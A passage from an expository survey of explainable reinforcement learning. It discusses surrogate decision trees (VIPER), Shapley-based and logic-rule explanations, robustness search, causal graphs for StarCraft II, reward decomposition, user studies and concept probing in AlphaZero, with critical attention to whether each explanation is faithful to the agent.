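2. Label each state with the action the network would take, and add it to the examples from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training set from all the examples, picking states more often if a mistake there could be costly.
4. Fit a new tree to this set and return to step 1.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the best tree. The weight of a state in step 3 is

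$$w(s) = V^{\pi^*}(s) - \min_{a} Q^{\pi^*}(s,a)$$

where π* is the network's policy. This is the reward the network can expect from state s, minus what it could expect if it first took the worst available action. When the ball is far away, the paddle has time to recover from a wrong move, so the weight is small. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the weight is large.

Bastani and colleagues use an artificial example to show why the weights matter. In a corridor, the network goes left and turns off at one square to collect the maximum reward. A policy that always goes left matches the network everywhere except at that square, but it earns nothing because it misses the turn. A policy that always goes right disagrees with the network almost everywhere, yet it collects a different reward that is less than one point below the maximum. Choosing the policy that agrees more often with the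 network would therefore select the one that earns much less.

*MAVIPER* (2022) later extended the method to games with several learning agents.

### What the Pong tree made it possible to prove

The network played Atari Pong from screen images. The tree received a short list of numbers extracted from those images, describing the position and motion of the ball and paddle. After 80 rounds of ten games, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes, counting both questions and final actions. This tree scored 21 out of 21, the same as the network. An earlier method that treats all mistakes as equally bad needed 7,967 nodes to reach that score. Bastani and colleagues did not report how often the tree's actions matched the network's, and they did not test the tree on people.

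The researchers could verify only a modest property of this tree. For five random states, they calculated how far all the input numbers could shift before the tree's action might change. The answers ranged from 0.5 to 2.8, and each took under three seconds to compute. A verification tool for neural networks, run on a network with the same kind of inputs, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and ran out of time after an hour on the fifth. None of this shows that the tree wins. Proving that would require equations for how the game moves the ball, which the researchers did not have for Atari Pong.

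They therefore built a toy version with known physics, in which a wall replaces the opponent. VIPER extracted a 31-node tree that played it perfectly in test games. The researchers then wrote the claim "the paddle never misses" as a set of linear inequalities and had a solver look for an exception. The inequalities covered every start in the upper half of the screen, given a minimum vertical speed for the ball. The solver found that the paddle could oscillate and miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. Either adding one question at the top of the tree or slightly lengthening the paddle fixed the problem, and with either change the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses the toy game.

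### Later surrogates for Atari, a warehouse and chess

Trees are harder to fit when the input is a raw screen instead of meaningful numbers. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* extends SILVER, a method for simple tasks with two actions, to the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man and RoadRunner. A neural network condenses each screen to 16 numbers, and the method computes their Shapley values in states from 1,000 games. It sorts the states into one cluster per action and finds a point on the boundary between each pair of clusters. It then labels each boundary point with the action the original policy takes there, and fits a tree or a regression formula to the results. Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, which make 36 pairs of clusters, so the tree or formula is fitted to only 36 points.

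Agreement with the original policy was a poor guide to playing strength. One regression formula matched a Ms. Pac-Man policy in 82.9 percent of states but played badly, while a tree for RoadRunner matched its policy in only 54.7 percent of states and slightly outscored it. As in the corridor, performance depends partly on which states the disagreements occur in.

Thirty people each worked through four situations with the Ms. Pac-Man tree, then rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. The researchers conclude that the method increases trust and understanding. But the tree branches on tests such as whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283. The researchers acknowledge that these features have no explicit meaning, so a person can follow the branches correctly without learning anything about ghosts or pellets.

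A successor, *ReShap*, drops the boundary points and fits its surrogates to all the states recorded in the original policy's games. This gives the surrogates far more examples, but only from those games, which is the weakness VIPER was designed to avoid. Decision trees generally did best among the surrogates. In the human study, participants infer the surrogate's actions and watch clips of the surrogate and the original policy to rate their trust in each.

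Rules can use ordinary concepts if a person supplies the vocabulary. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) search for the shortest set of logical rules that reproduces a set of examples. In one of their tasks, two robots deliver requested shelves in a warehouse. One learned rule is that a robot carrying nothing moves forward if a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north.

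Veronese and colleagues measure agreement by checking whether the rules call for each action the robot performed. In the warehouse, this "activation rate" rose during training from around 8 percent to almost 30 percent, so the final rules still missed most of what the robots did. The rules for loading a shelf were the most reliable, including in larger warehouses. The measure is lenient because it doesn't count cases where the rules call for an action the robot didn't take, so a rule to always load would score 100 percent for loading. The researchers compare the rules with recorded play but don't use them to control the robots, and they leave evaluation with users to future work.

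In *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026) learn rules for choosing chess moves. Each rule can be run as a program that takes a position and returns a move. Their example is the fork, a tactic in which one piece attacks two opposing pieces at once. The program makes the move, then checks that the moved piece attacks two different squares holding opposing pieces.

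The rules imitate human beginners rather than a trained network. Krishnan and colleagues learned them from 1,297 moves in beginners' online games and tested them on 100 more. They used the chess engine Stockfish 14 to measure how far each suggested move was from the beginner's, and the rules' moves were closer than randomly chosen ones. Random choice is a weak baseline, and closeness to beginners' moves is little evidence of playing strength, because a rule that imitated beginners perfectly would also copy their blunders. The researchers have not yet tested whether players understand the rules or improve by using them.

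### Agreeing on every test for different reasons

Like the two rock-paper-scissors networks, a surrogate and its network can agree in every test but work differently, so they may disagree in a new state. In an invented version of Pong, a network forecasts the ball's height on arrival by multiplying the ball's vertical speed by the number of steps left and adding the result to its current height. The network then moves the paddle towards that forecast, while a surrogate moves it towards the ball's current height.

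| State | Ball height | Vertical speed | Steps to arrival | Paddle height | Network's forecast | Network | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 12 | +1 | 4 | 10 | 16 | up | up |
| Tested | 6 | −1 | 4 | 10 | 2 | down | down |
| Tested | 15 | −1 | 2 | 8 | 13 | up | up |
| New | 12 | −1 | 4 | 10 | 8 | down | up |

Fidelity on the tested states is 100 percent, but "it follows the ball" is a false description of the network. In the new state, the ball is above the paddle and falling, while the paddle moves up.

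Adding that state to the examples would help the surrogate agree with the policy more often, and VIPER's loop is good at finding such states, but the explanation still wouldn't be faithful. A standard tree compares one number at a time with a threshold, so it could approximate the forecast through hundreds of comparisons of height, speed and time without calculating it.

Similarly, in toy Pong, the network and the 31-node tree both played perfectly in test games, but Bastani and colleagues report that the network did not share the tree's losing case. Anyone who used the tree to explain the network would have wrongly concluded that the network had this fault. The researchers add that the network may have other losing cases that they had no way of finding.

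Fidelity is also easy to achieve when the recorded games contain little variety. One of the Ms. Pac-Man policies in *ReShap* took the same action throughout its recorded games. A rule that always picks that action would match the policy in every recorded state, but it would not show why the network chose that action or whether a different screen would change its choice.

### When the tree plays instead of the network

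The objection no longer applies if the tree replaces the network. The tests on the path from the top of the tree to the action are then the computation that produced the action, so the explanation is faithful by construction. In toy Pong, the proof that the paddle never misses applies to the tree that is playing. The proof also helps show whether the moves are good, which a faithful description alone would not.

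Replacing a network with a tree can weaken performance somewhat. In a simulated running task called half-cheetah, Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree with 9,757 nodes that scored 4,014, against the network's 4,189. A tree of that size is hard to understand as a whole, even though anyone can trace a single decision through it. The Atari trees built with SILVER replace only part of the network, because they still need a neural network to turn the screen into 16 numbers, and the trees don't explain how it arrives at them.

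Researchers can also skip the imitation and search directly for a program that plays well. In a separate experiment, Krishnan and colleagues trained a network to write short programs for Karel, a simple grid world. The network's best maze program earned an average reward of 1.0, compared with 0.97 for an earlier method, though its programs did worse on one of the six tasks. The network is opaque, but it isn't used once a program is running.

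### STACHE: searching around a single decision

Sometimes the network must be kept, and the aim is to measure how much a state can change before the network chooses a different action. Bastani and colleagues calculated how far the inputs to their Pong tree could shift without changing its action. Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, test the original policy by running it on nearby states, without a surrogate.

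A user first describes each state as a list of factors, such as a taxi's coordinates and its passenger's location. The distance between two states s and s′ is

$$d(s,s') = \sum_{j \in N} |x_j - x'_j| + \sum_{j \in C} \mathbb{1}\{x_j \neq x'_j\}$$

where $x_j$ is the value of factor j, N is the set of numerical factors and C is the set of factors that are just categories. Moving the taxi by one cell counts as one step, and so does moving the passenger to any other location.

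The search starts at the state in question and checks every state one step away. If the policy takes the same action in a state, that state joins the "robustness region" and the search continues to its neighbours. If the action differs, the search records the state and does not continue past it. The search ends when it has found the whole connected region in which the action stays the same. The recorded states nearest the start are the smallest changes that alter the action. The search can't miss a nearer one, because every state before it on the shortest route would share the original action and so be in the region.

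Elashkin and Grumberg applied this to Taxi, a small grid game in which the player drives a passenger to a destination. When the taxi was at the passenger's location, a fully trained policy picked the passenger up, and the region contained three states that differed only in the destination. Moving the taxi or the passenger changed the action. This is strong evidence about behaviour, because it shows that the destination made no difference to the choice within that region. In another state, where the taxi had to drive south to reach the passenger, the region contained 125 states.

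The size of a region is harder to interpret. Elashkin and Grumberg take the three-state region as a sign of precision, since a pickup is right only in a few situations. In MiniGrid, another grid game, they take a two-state region around a decision to move forward as a sign of brittleness. Either reading may be right, but checking it requires knowing which action would be correct in the neighbouring states.

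The results exactly describe the network's inputs and outputs, but not how it computes its choice. The method also assumes that the policy always takes the same action in a given state, which excludes mixed strategies such as those used in rock-paper-scissors.

The main practical limit is the number of states, because the search has to run the policy on every state in the region and along its border. Taxi has only 500 states. For an Atari network that takes in 28,224 pixel values, an input can have 56,448 neighbours that differ by one shade in one pixel, and about 1.6 billion inputs can be two such changes away. Elashkin and Grumberg offer a shorter search that stops once it has found all the smallest changes, but on raw pixels even those might mean nothing to a person. Describing states with a few well-chosen factors makes the search manageable, although the choice of factors can affect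 which states count as close.

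## StarCraft II: explanations tested on people

Once a person has described a game by a few meaningful factors, they can also draw a diagram of how those factors affect one another. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) did this for StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources, construct buildings, train an army and try to destroy their opponent. They used the diagram to answer questions about a network's play and tested the answers on 120 people. They and several later teams wanted to know whether an explanation helps anyone, which a count of matching actions cannot show.

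### A causal graph of the game

The network played a simplified version of StarCraft II with nine variables and four actions: building a supply depot, building barracks, training soldiers and attacking. The variables include the numbers of workers (W), supply depots (S), barracks (B) and army units ($A_n$), and the numbers of enemy units and buildings destroyed ($D_u$ and $D_b$).

In Madumal and colleagues' action influence model, a designer draws an arrow wherever an action allows one variable to affect another, and labels the arrow with that action. Arrows labelled "train soldiers" run from depots and barracks to army units, because depots raise the limit on army size and barracks produce the soldiers.

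The designer supplies only the arrows, and the size of each effect comes from the network's training games. Every step of training leaves a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. From these records, a regression fits a separate equation for each variable and each action that affects it, such as

$$S \approx F_{S,\text{depot}}(W), \qquad A_n \approx F_{A_n,\text{train}}(S, B)$$

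A step in which the network built a depot updates only the depot equation.

To answer "why this action?", the method starts at the variable the action changes and follows the arrows to the variables that bring reward. If this chain of variables is long, the explanation includes only the first and last. The chain for building a supply depot, from depots to army units to destroyed units and buildings, is short enough to include in full.

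### "Why not build barracks?"

In the paper's worked example, the network builds a supply depot when it has 12 workers, one depot, two barracks and 22 army units, and has destroyed 10 enemy units and 7 buildings. A viewer asks why it didn't build barracks. The method then takes four steps:

1. It follows the arrows from the action taken: depots, army units, destroyed units and buildings.
2. It does the same for the alternative: barracks, army units, destroyed units and buildings.
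3. It works out the conditions under which, according to the model, barracks would have been the better choice. These match the current state except that there are three depots.
4. It keeps only the difference, one depot against three, and adds the goal at the end of the chain.

A template turns this into a sentence: building a depot is more desirable because it gives the player more depots, and the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

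The contrast depends on the number three, but the paper does not make clear where that number comes from. The formal definition recalculates only the variables that barracks affect, which do not include depots. Elsewhere, Madumal and colleagues describe the number as the optimal value at that moment. The finished sentence also omits the number, so the viewer never learns that two more depots would have changed the answer.

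### What the 120 people could predict

The participants came from the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk and were split into four equal groups. They first watched five clips with their group's type of explanation, then watched eight new clips and predicted the network's next action in each. A correct prediction earned two points, "I don't know" earned one, and a wrong prediction earned none.

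| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 8.53 |
| Which variable an action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| Causal graph, detailed version | 10.20 |
| Causal graph, simpler version | 10.90 |

Answering "I don't know" every time would have earned 8 points. Participants scored significantly higher with the simpler graph than with no explanation (p = 0.006) or with statements about single variables (p = 0.034). Scores with the detailed graph did not differ significantly from those in either of those conditions. Without credit for "I don't know", participants averaged about 5.5 correct predictions out of eight with the simpler graph and 4.2 with no explanation.

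Satisfaction and trust did not simply follow the predictions. People rated the simpler graph's explanations as more complete, satisfying and sufficiently detailed than the statements about single variables, but neither their ratings of their own understanding nor any of their ratings of trust differed significantly. Madumal and colleagues suggest that the network may not be a trustworthy StarCraft player, in which case a good explanation should not raise trust in it.

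### Right about the game, wrong about the agent

The action influence model describes how actions affect the game. Madumal and colleagues define it as an approximation of the environment's causal structure. They use computer tests to check whether such models are "faithful to the problem", which is different from being faithful to the network.

In an invented example, two networks play this version of StarCraft. One counts its depots and builds another if it has fewer than three, or barracks otherwise. The other follows a memorised building order timed by the game clock. At the moment in the worked example, both build a depot. The rules of the game determine what a depot does, so both networks' records would yield much the same equations, and the method would give the same answer for both.

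Suppose a researcher edits the state so that there are already three depots. The network that counts depots builds barracks, while the one that follows the clock builds another depot. The contrast between one depot and three therefore correctly explained the first network's choice but not the second's. The graph described the game correctly in both cases, because more depots do make a larger army possible.

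With linear equations, the model predicted the network's next action with 94.7 percent accuracy in StarCraft II and 56.9 to 83.8 percent in five other environments. It predicts the action whose equation gives the largest difference between the predicted and current values, assuming that the network is trying to follow the best policy. High accuracy therefore shows only that the network often takes actions that are sensible when judged by the graph.

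People may have improved for a similar reason. Someone who learns from the graph that armies need depots can better predict what any competent player will do. However, participants with more StarCraft experience did not score significantly higher, which counts against this explanation, although Madumal and colleagues note that their scenario differed from the standard game.

A follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), adds a decision tree that represents the policy and a prediction of the later action that the current one makes possible. It includes the prediction because 30 people who wrote their own explanations of StarCraft play mostly mentioned such later actions. In a study of 90 people, the new explanations led to better results than two alternatives. The tree does represent the agent's choices, but it is a surrogate and has the same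 limits as the trees fitted to Pong.

Another approach is to learn the causal model by experiment. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) randomly disturb a policy's actions and measure the effect on total reward. They then train a simpler model to respond to these disturbances roughly as the original system does. This ties the model to a particular policy's behaviour, but the disturbances come after the network has chosen an action, so they don't reveal how it chose.

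### Splitting the expected reward into named parts

Reward decomposition explains a choice through numbers that the agent itself uses. The designer divides the reward into types, such as damage to enemies and damage to friends, and the agent learns a separate action value for each type c. The total is their sum:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

The agent takes the action with the highest total. In an invented example, it chooses between two targets:

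| Target | Damage to enemies | Damage to friends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy fort | +120 | −70 | 50 |
| Enemy tank | +60 | −5 | 55 |

By choosing the tank, the agent gives up 60 points of damage to enemies to avoid 65 points of harm to friends. The totals alone would show only that the tank scores slightly higher. This explanation is faithful because the program adds these numbers to choose its action, but it doesn't explain how each network computes its number.

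In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested the method on 124 students with no training in AI. They built a simple strategy game in which the agent repeatedly chooses one of four map quadrants to attack. The agent has a separate neural network for each of six reward types. One group saw only the game. The others also saw saliency maps, bars showing the expected rewards, or both. At each of 14 decisions, students predicted the agent's target before seeing its choice and the explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

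Students who saw both kinds of explanation wrote significantly better descriptions than those who saw only the game. Neither kind alone produced a significant improvement. But predictions did not improve overall, and at three of the 14 decisions the students with both explanations were the least accurate group and those with none were the most accurate. Some students complained about the amount of information. At every decision, seeing both explanations added more time than the two added separately.

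The reward bars also revealed a flaw in the agent, which predicted heavy penalties for harming friends even when it was about to attack an enemy. After training, however, it never seemed to attack friends if it had another option. Anderson and colleagues traced this "paranoia" to training, when the agent sometimes acted at random and hit its own side. Its learning rule included those accidents in the estimates, which stayed the same after the random actions stopped. Only eight students noticed the problem, and all of them had seen the bars. The bars accurately showed the agent's estimates, but those estimates were wrong about what would happen in the game. A designer's causal graph can have the opposite problem, describing the game correctly while misrepresenting the agent.

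This advantage depends on the agent using the separate values. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) trains extra networks alongside an ordinary agent, one for each source of reward, and uses them to explain the agent's choices. The extra networks learn from the same experience as the agent. People who saw these explanations were better at guessing what the agent would do, but the explanations are based on values that the agent doesn't use to choose its actions.

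### CausalXRL: learning the arrows from recorded games

In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) criticise action influence models because a designer must supply the graph. They add that in games with many units, arrows tied to actions often state the obvious, such as that attacking units destroy the enemy's base. Their method learns the arrows from recorded games. They applied it to MicroRTS, a small research game with bases, workers, barracks, and light, heavy and ranged soldiers.

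Experts first choose the variables, such as how many units of each type each side has. For every ordered pair of variables, a statistical model predicts how one will change, given the other and all the remaining variables x. The estimated effect is

$$\tau = f(1,x) - f(0,x)$$

where f is the model's prediction, 1 means that the source variable is one standard deviation above its average, and 0 means that it is at its average. The model produces a range of estimates, and the method draws an arrow if the middle 95 percent of them are all positive or all negative. A global graph covers all the recorded games, while a local causal model shows the effects in a single state.

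In one state, the local model linked more blue barracks to more blue ranged units, and more blue ranged units to fewer red heavy units. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a promising strategy, and a blue ranged unit later destroyed a red heavy unit. But the recorded games combine the rules, the agent's habits and those of its opponent, a competition-winning bot, so an arrow in the model could come from any of these. The method can also miss real dependencies. Tightening the threshold from 90 to 95 percent removed the arrow from red barracks to red heavy units, although only barracks can produce them.

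Zhang and colleagues say that the graphs are surrogates for the policy's behaviour and do not recover its internal reasoning. Their method predicted the agent's actions with 86.0 to 91.4 percent accuracy across four environments and beat an ordinary decision tree in three of them. They tested only states in which the graph had an arrow leading to the action.

They also recruited eight experts, each with more than seven years' experience of real-time strategy games. The experts answered multiple-choice questions about what would happen next, with and without the local causal model. All eight answers were correct with the model, compared with four of eight without it. Without the model, the experts could look at earlier states and at scores based on Shapley values for each feature. They couldn't look at earlier states when they had the model.

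These figures represent one answer per expert in each condition, and the difference comes from four people who were right with the causal model and wrong without it. If the two conditions were equally helpful, four such differences would all be in the same direction by chance one time in eight. Zhang and colleagues call the results exploratory and suggestive, and note that they did not design the study for statistical comparisons.

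The questions also limit what the result can show about the agent. One question asked which type of allied unit would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units. An expert with the causal model could answer by looking for an arrow from enemy heavy units, without knowing how the network selects actions. The question therefore tests whether the graph is readable and right about the game.

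### Explaining a team without a central controller

A graph of unit counts treats each side as one player. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) studies teams in which each agent has its own policy, sees only nearby squares and acts without a shared clock. The records show the order in which each agent completed its own tasks, but often not the order in which different agents completed theirs relative to each other.

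The method summarises each run of the game as a Hasse diagram, which shows only the known orderings. It creates a node for each task, lists the agents that completed it, and draws an arrow between each agent's consecutive tasks. It then deletes any arrow between two tasks that a longer path already connects. If robot 1 does task A and robot 2 does task B before they do task C together, while robot 3 does task D elsewhere, the diagram has arrows from A to C and from B to C, but D has no known order relative to the others.

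The diagrams from many simulated runs supply the answers to three kinds of question:

- For "when do robots 1 and 2 do C?", an algorithm finds the shortest set of conditions that separates the points where they did C from the other points. The answer here would be that A and B must be complete and that D may need to be.
- For "why don't they do C when only A is complete?", the method compares that situation with successful cases and reports that B is missing.
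- For "what happens after C?", it lists the tasks that came directly afterwards and those that may have done so.

Boggess and colleagues compared their method with one designed for single agents, which they applied to each agent separately. In one study, 20 people answered an average of 4.25 of six questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with the old ones, but rated the new ones higher only for completeness. In another study, 21 people made significantly more correct predictions with the new answers for all three kinds of question, and rated those answers higher on all seven scales, including trust.

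The method doesn't justify the word "must". If A came before C in every run, the answer lists A as a requirement, but robot 1 may simply pass A on its way to C and not need it. Checking this would require removing A and running the policies again. An answer can also list too many "may" conditions to be helpful. In a warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the answer to a "when" question contained 153 possible conditions and no certain ones.

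### Feeling informed and being right

A rating records how a person feels about an explanation, which can differ greatly from what it helps them do. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life quickly. They showed 100 people game states with explanations and asked which of the four goals the agent had. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

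| Explanation | Correct goal | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation from training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People felt that they understood the agent's goal almost as well from the description as from the video, but their accuracy with the description was close to chance. They marked 48 of their answers with the description "very confident", and only 20.8 percent of those were correct. *XRL-Bench* (2024), a set of computer tests for explanations, makes the related point that relying too much on human evaluation can favour persuasive explanations.

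Towers and colleagues could check the answers because they had set the goals themselves, but a person can identify an agent's goal without knowing how it chooses its actions.

### When a correct prediction is enough

One defense of these studies is that many users need only correct predictions. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that researchers should judge explanations by whether they affect what people do, and measure this with objective tasks suited to the audience. Someone playing alongside either of the invented StarCraft networks can plan around the next depot without knowing whether the network used the depot count or the clock.

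That is a good reply as long as the user's situations resemble the tested ones. If the network actually builds barracks at a set time in the game, a teammate who has learned that it builds them once it has three depots will be wrong, and may discover this only in a game where three depots are built early.

Users who want to change an agent's behaviour need more from an explanation. Alabdulkarim and colleagues describe a robot that takes a longer route to avoid stairs, and suggest that a user who learns this could block the stairs off. If the robot were avoiding something else on the short route, blocking the stairs would make no difference. The explanation doesn't need to cover the network's activations, but it has to be right about which change would alter the route. A researcher can test that by blocking the stairs and running the policy again.

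## AlphaZero: human and new chess concepts in a self-taught network

A designer chose the variables in the StarCraft graphs, and the network may not have tracked them. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for a long list of human chess concepts in the activations of AlphaZero's network. Researchers had already found human concepts in image classifiers and language models, but those networks had learned from material made by people. AlphaZero learned chess by self-play alone, so any human concept in its network had to arise from the game.

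The team, which included former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, studied the network without its search. Their results therefore concern the network's move probabilities **p** and its estimate v of the game's result, not the moves the full program chooses.

### From a chess idea to a number

For McGrath and colleagues, a concept is any function that takes a position and returns a number. A simple one returns 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. A more complex one is mobility, a score for how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a chess engine whose programmers wrote its evaluation by hand out of such scores. The researchers programmed another 116, including forks and pins. (A pinned piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable piece behind it.)

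The main body of AlphaZero's network has 20 layers, each with 16,384 activations. To look for a concept in layer d, the researchers trained a probe that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Training chooses the weights w and a constant b that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(w\cdot z^d_n + b - c_n\big)^2 + \lambda\big(\lVert w\rVert_1 + |b|\big)$$

Here $z^d_n$ is the list of activations for position n, and $c_n$ is the concept's true value there. The first term is the average squared error. The second term is a constant λ times the sum of the weights' sizes, and it pushes most weights to zero. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe also converts its sum into a probability.

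Each probe learned from 50,000 to 100,000 positions from human games. The researchers scored it on separate positions, with 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for doing no better than guessing. They trained a new probe for each combination of concept and layer at many points during a million steps of AlphaZero's training. Because the positions and procedure stayed the same, any change in the score had to come from the network.

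### Checking that the probe did not learn the concept itself

A flexible enough probe could learn to work out a concept from the locations of the pieces, and it would then "find" the concept in any network that passed those locations on. Limiting the probe to a weighted sum of a few activations makes this harder. McGrath and colleagues also compared their scores with three baselines:

- a probe on the network's input, which shows what is readable before any layer has done its work;
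- a probe on a network with random weights, which shows what the layers make readable without any learning;
- a probe for random labels instead of a concept, which scored zero everywhere.

The longer preprint, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), has an example that shows why the baselines matter. A probe can count each side's pieces from the input alone, so finding those counts in layer 10 is no evidence of learning. But the difference in material (how much more one side's pieces are worth than the other's) became readable only after training, and was more readable in deeper layers.

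A rising score means that the network has put information about the position into a form that a simple weighted sum can extract. Strictly speaking, no layer can add such information, since the board already determines whether a king is in check. The preprint compares this to an encrypted photograph, which contains everything the original does but is far harder to use.

Limiting the probe to a few weights can also make it miss a concept that the network represents. For example, the network might mark the square of any queen that is open to capture. The queen could be on any of 64 squares, but the probe would cover only the most common ones. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent.

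### When the concepts appear

Many concepts remained hard for probes to read until about training step 32,000. After that, probe scores rose quickly with depth and typically levelled off around layer 10. For instance, the probe for Stockfish's total evaluation scored above 0.75 from layer 10 onward once training had reached step 64,000. A second training run from different random weights gave similar results. Some concepts never became readable, and many of those involved pawns.

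Other concepts, including Stockfish's scores for threats and material imbalance, were easiest to read in an early layer and became harder to read in later layers. McGrath and colleagues suggest that later layers either use this information and discard it or store it in a form that a linear probe can't read. By contrast, the probe for whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move kept improving through the whole network. The researchers take this as a sign that the network looks at least one move ahead, even without search.

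The probe for Stockfish's total evaluation also made informative errors. Among the positions where it was furthest off, it rated 12 more highly for White than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore such captures because its search follows exchanges to the end before evaluating. AlphaZero's network has no guarantee that exchanges are finished when it evaluates a position. So the probe's errors reflected something in AlphaZero's activations, and the probe had not simply learned to copy Stockfish's formula.

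To see how the concepts relate to the network's output, the researchers fitted a formula that predicts v from a few Stockfish scores. Material began to predict v around training step 16,000, and king safety, threats and mobility from about step 32,000. When they used only piece counts, the weights settled near the values beginners learn for each piece.

Before seeing the other results, Kramnik studied random samples of 100 games between earlier and later versions of the network and came to similar conclusions. He judged that the version from step 16,000 had a crude grasp of material, that the version from step 32,000 had corrected this, and that the next version improved mainly in king safety. His agreement makes the order of learning more credible, but the formula for v is still a surrogate, with the same limits as the trees fitted to Pong.

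### Searching for concepts without a human name

Probes can find only concepts that somebody has already defined. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts in AlphaZero that people lack. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for a task and contains nothing irrelevant to it, and they represent it as a vector in the activations of one layer.

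Their method starts from AlphaZero's search. In a given position, the search settles on a preferred line of play, and its records also contain lines that it explored and rated lower. The method runs the positions from both lines through the network and looks for a vector v (a different quantity from the network's estimate v) that gives a higher score along the preferred line:

$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v\cdot z_t^{+} \;\ge\; v\cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every step } t \le T$$

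Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations after $t$ moves of the preferred and the inferior line. Minimising the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries keeps most entries at zero. In practice the left side of each inequality has to exceed the right by some margin, since a vector of zeros would otherwise satisfy them all. The problem is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck at a local optimum that is not the best overall.

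A miniature version with three activations shows how this works:

| Step | Preferred line | Inferior line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 5, 1) | (1, 5, 1) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (3, 4, 1) | (1, 6, 1) | (2, −2, 0) |

With a required margin of 1, the smallest solution is v = (1, 0, 0), which keeps only the first activation. The second also differs at step 2, but it can't separate the lines at step 1, and the third never differs.

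Some good plans work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. For these, Schut and colleagues reverse the inequality, so that the concept is weaker along the preferred line. They discard pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, because the choice between them may be arbitrary. They also add inferior lines that branch off from the preferred line at later moves, since each extra comparison rules out more vectors that fit by accident.

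Even so, the inequalities guarantee only that the vector correlates with the search's choice of line. If the queen happened to move more often in the chosen line, a vector that tracked queen moves could satisfy all the inequalities. Two further filters are meant to remove such vectors.

### Teachable to a network, and new to human play

The first filter tests whether another AI agent can learn the concept. For each vector, the team collected prototypes, which are positions whose best continuations satisfy the same inequalities, and used some of them to train an agent that did not yet know the concept. If the concept is useful, the agent should improve faster at playing similar positions, whereas prototypes for a random vector should bring no improvement. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the study's preprint, adds that the team used AlphaZero's training history to select complex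 positions.

The second filter compares AlphaZero's games with those of human players. Schut and colleagues first used 17,184 positions to count how many independent directions the network's activations span for each set of games. AlphaZero's games spanned more directions than grandmasters' games in layer 19, at the end of the network's main body, and in layer 23, which belongs to the part that produces the move probabilities. AlphaZero's games spanned fewer directions in the input, so more varied input does not explain the difference. The team searched for concepts in those two layers and kept a vector only if it contained information present in the space spanned by AlphaZero's games but missing from the space spanned by human games.

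This filter measures novelty against moves that people have played, as AlphaZero's network represents them. It would count an idea as new even if grandmasters know it but seldom use it, either because the positions that call for it are rare or because it is too risky against a human opponent.

In one prototype of a concept that passed, White's queen and rooks are lined up against Black's weakened king, on the right-hand side of the board as White sees it. Most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn or piece on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen to c1 and starts moving its pieces to the other side. The plan is slow and gives Black time to respond, but Schut and colleagues report that it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. They describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

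### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The players first tried to solve prototype positions on their own, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to positions with the same concepts, and finally solved positions again. Their score was how often they found AlphaZero's moves.

Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary and report that all four players improved after the learning phase. If each player had been as likely to get worse as to get better, all four would improve by chance one time in 16. The players' comments also suggested that they understood and appreciated AlphaZero's plans.

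*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* describes no control group, so it is hard to say what caused the improvement. The grandmasters may have learned the concepts, but they may also have learned something more general about the puzzles, such as that the obvious attacking move is usually wrong and a quiet one is worth a long look. A second group could have studied AlphaZero's moves in positions unrelated to the tested concepts. If those players had improved just as much, the concepts would not have been responsible.

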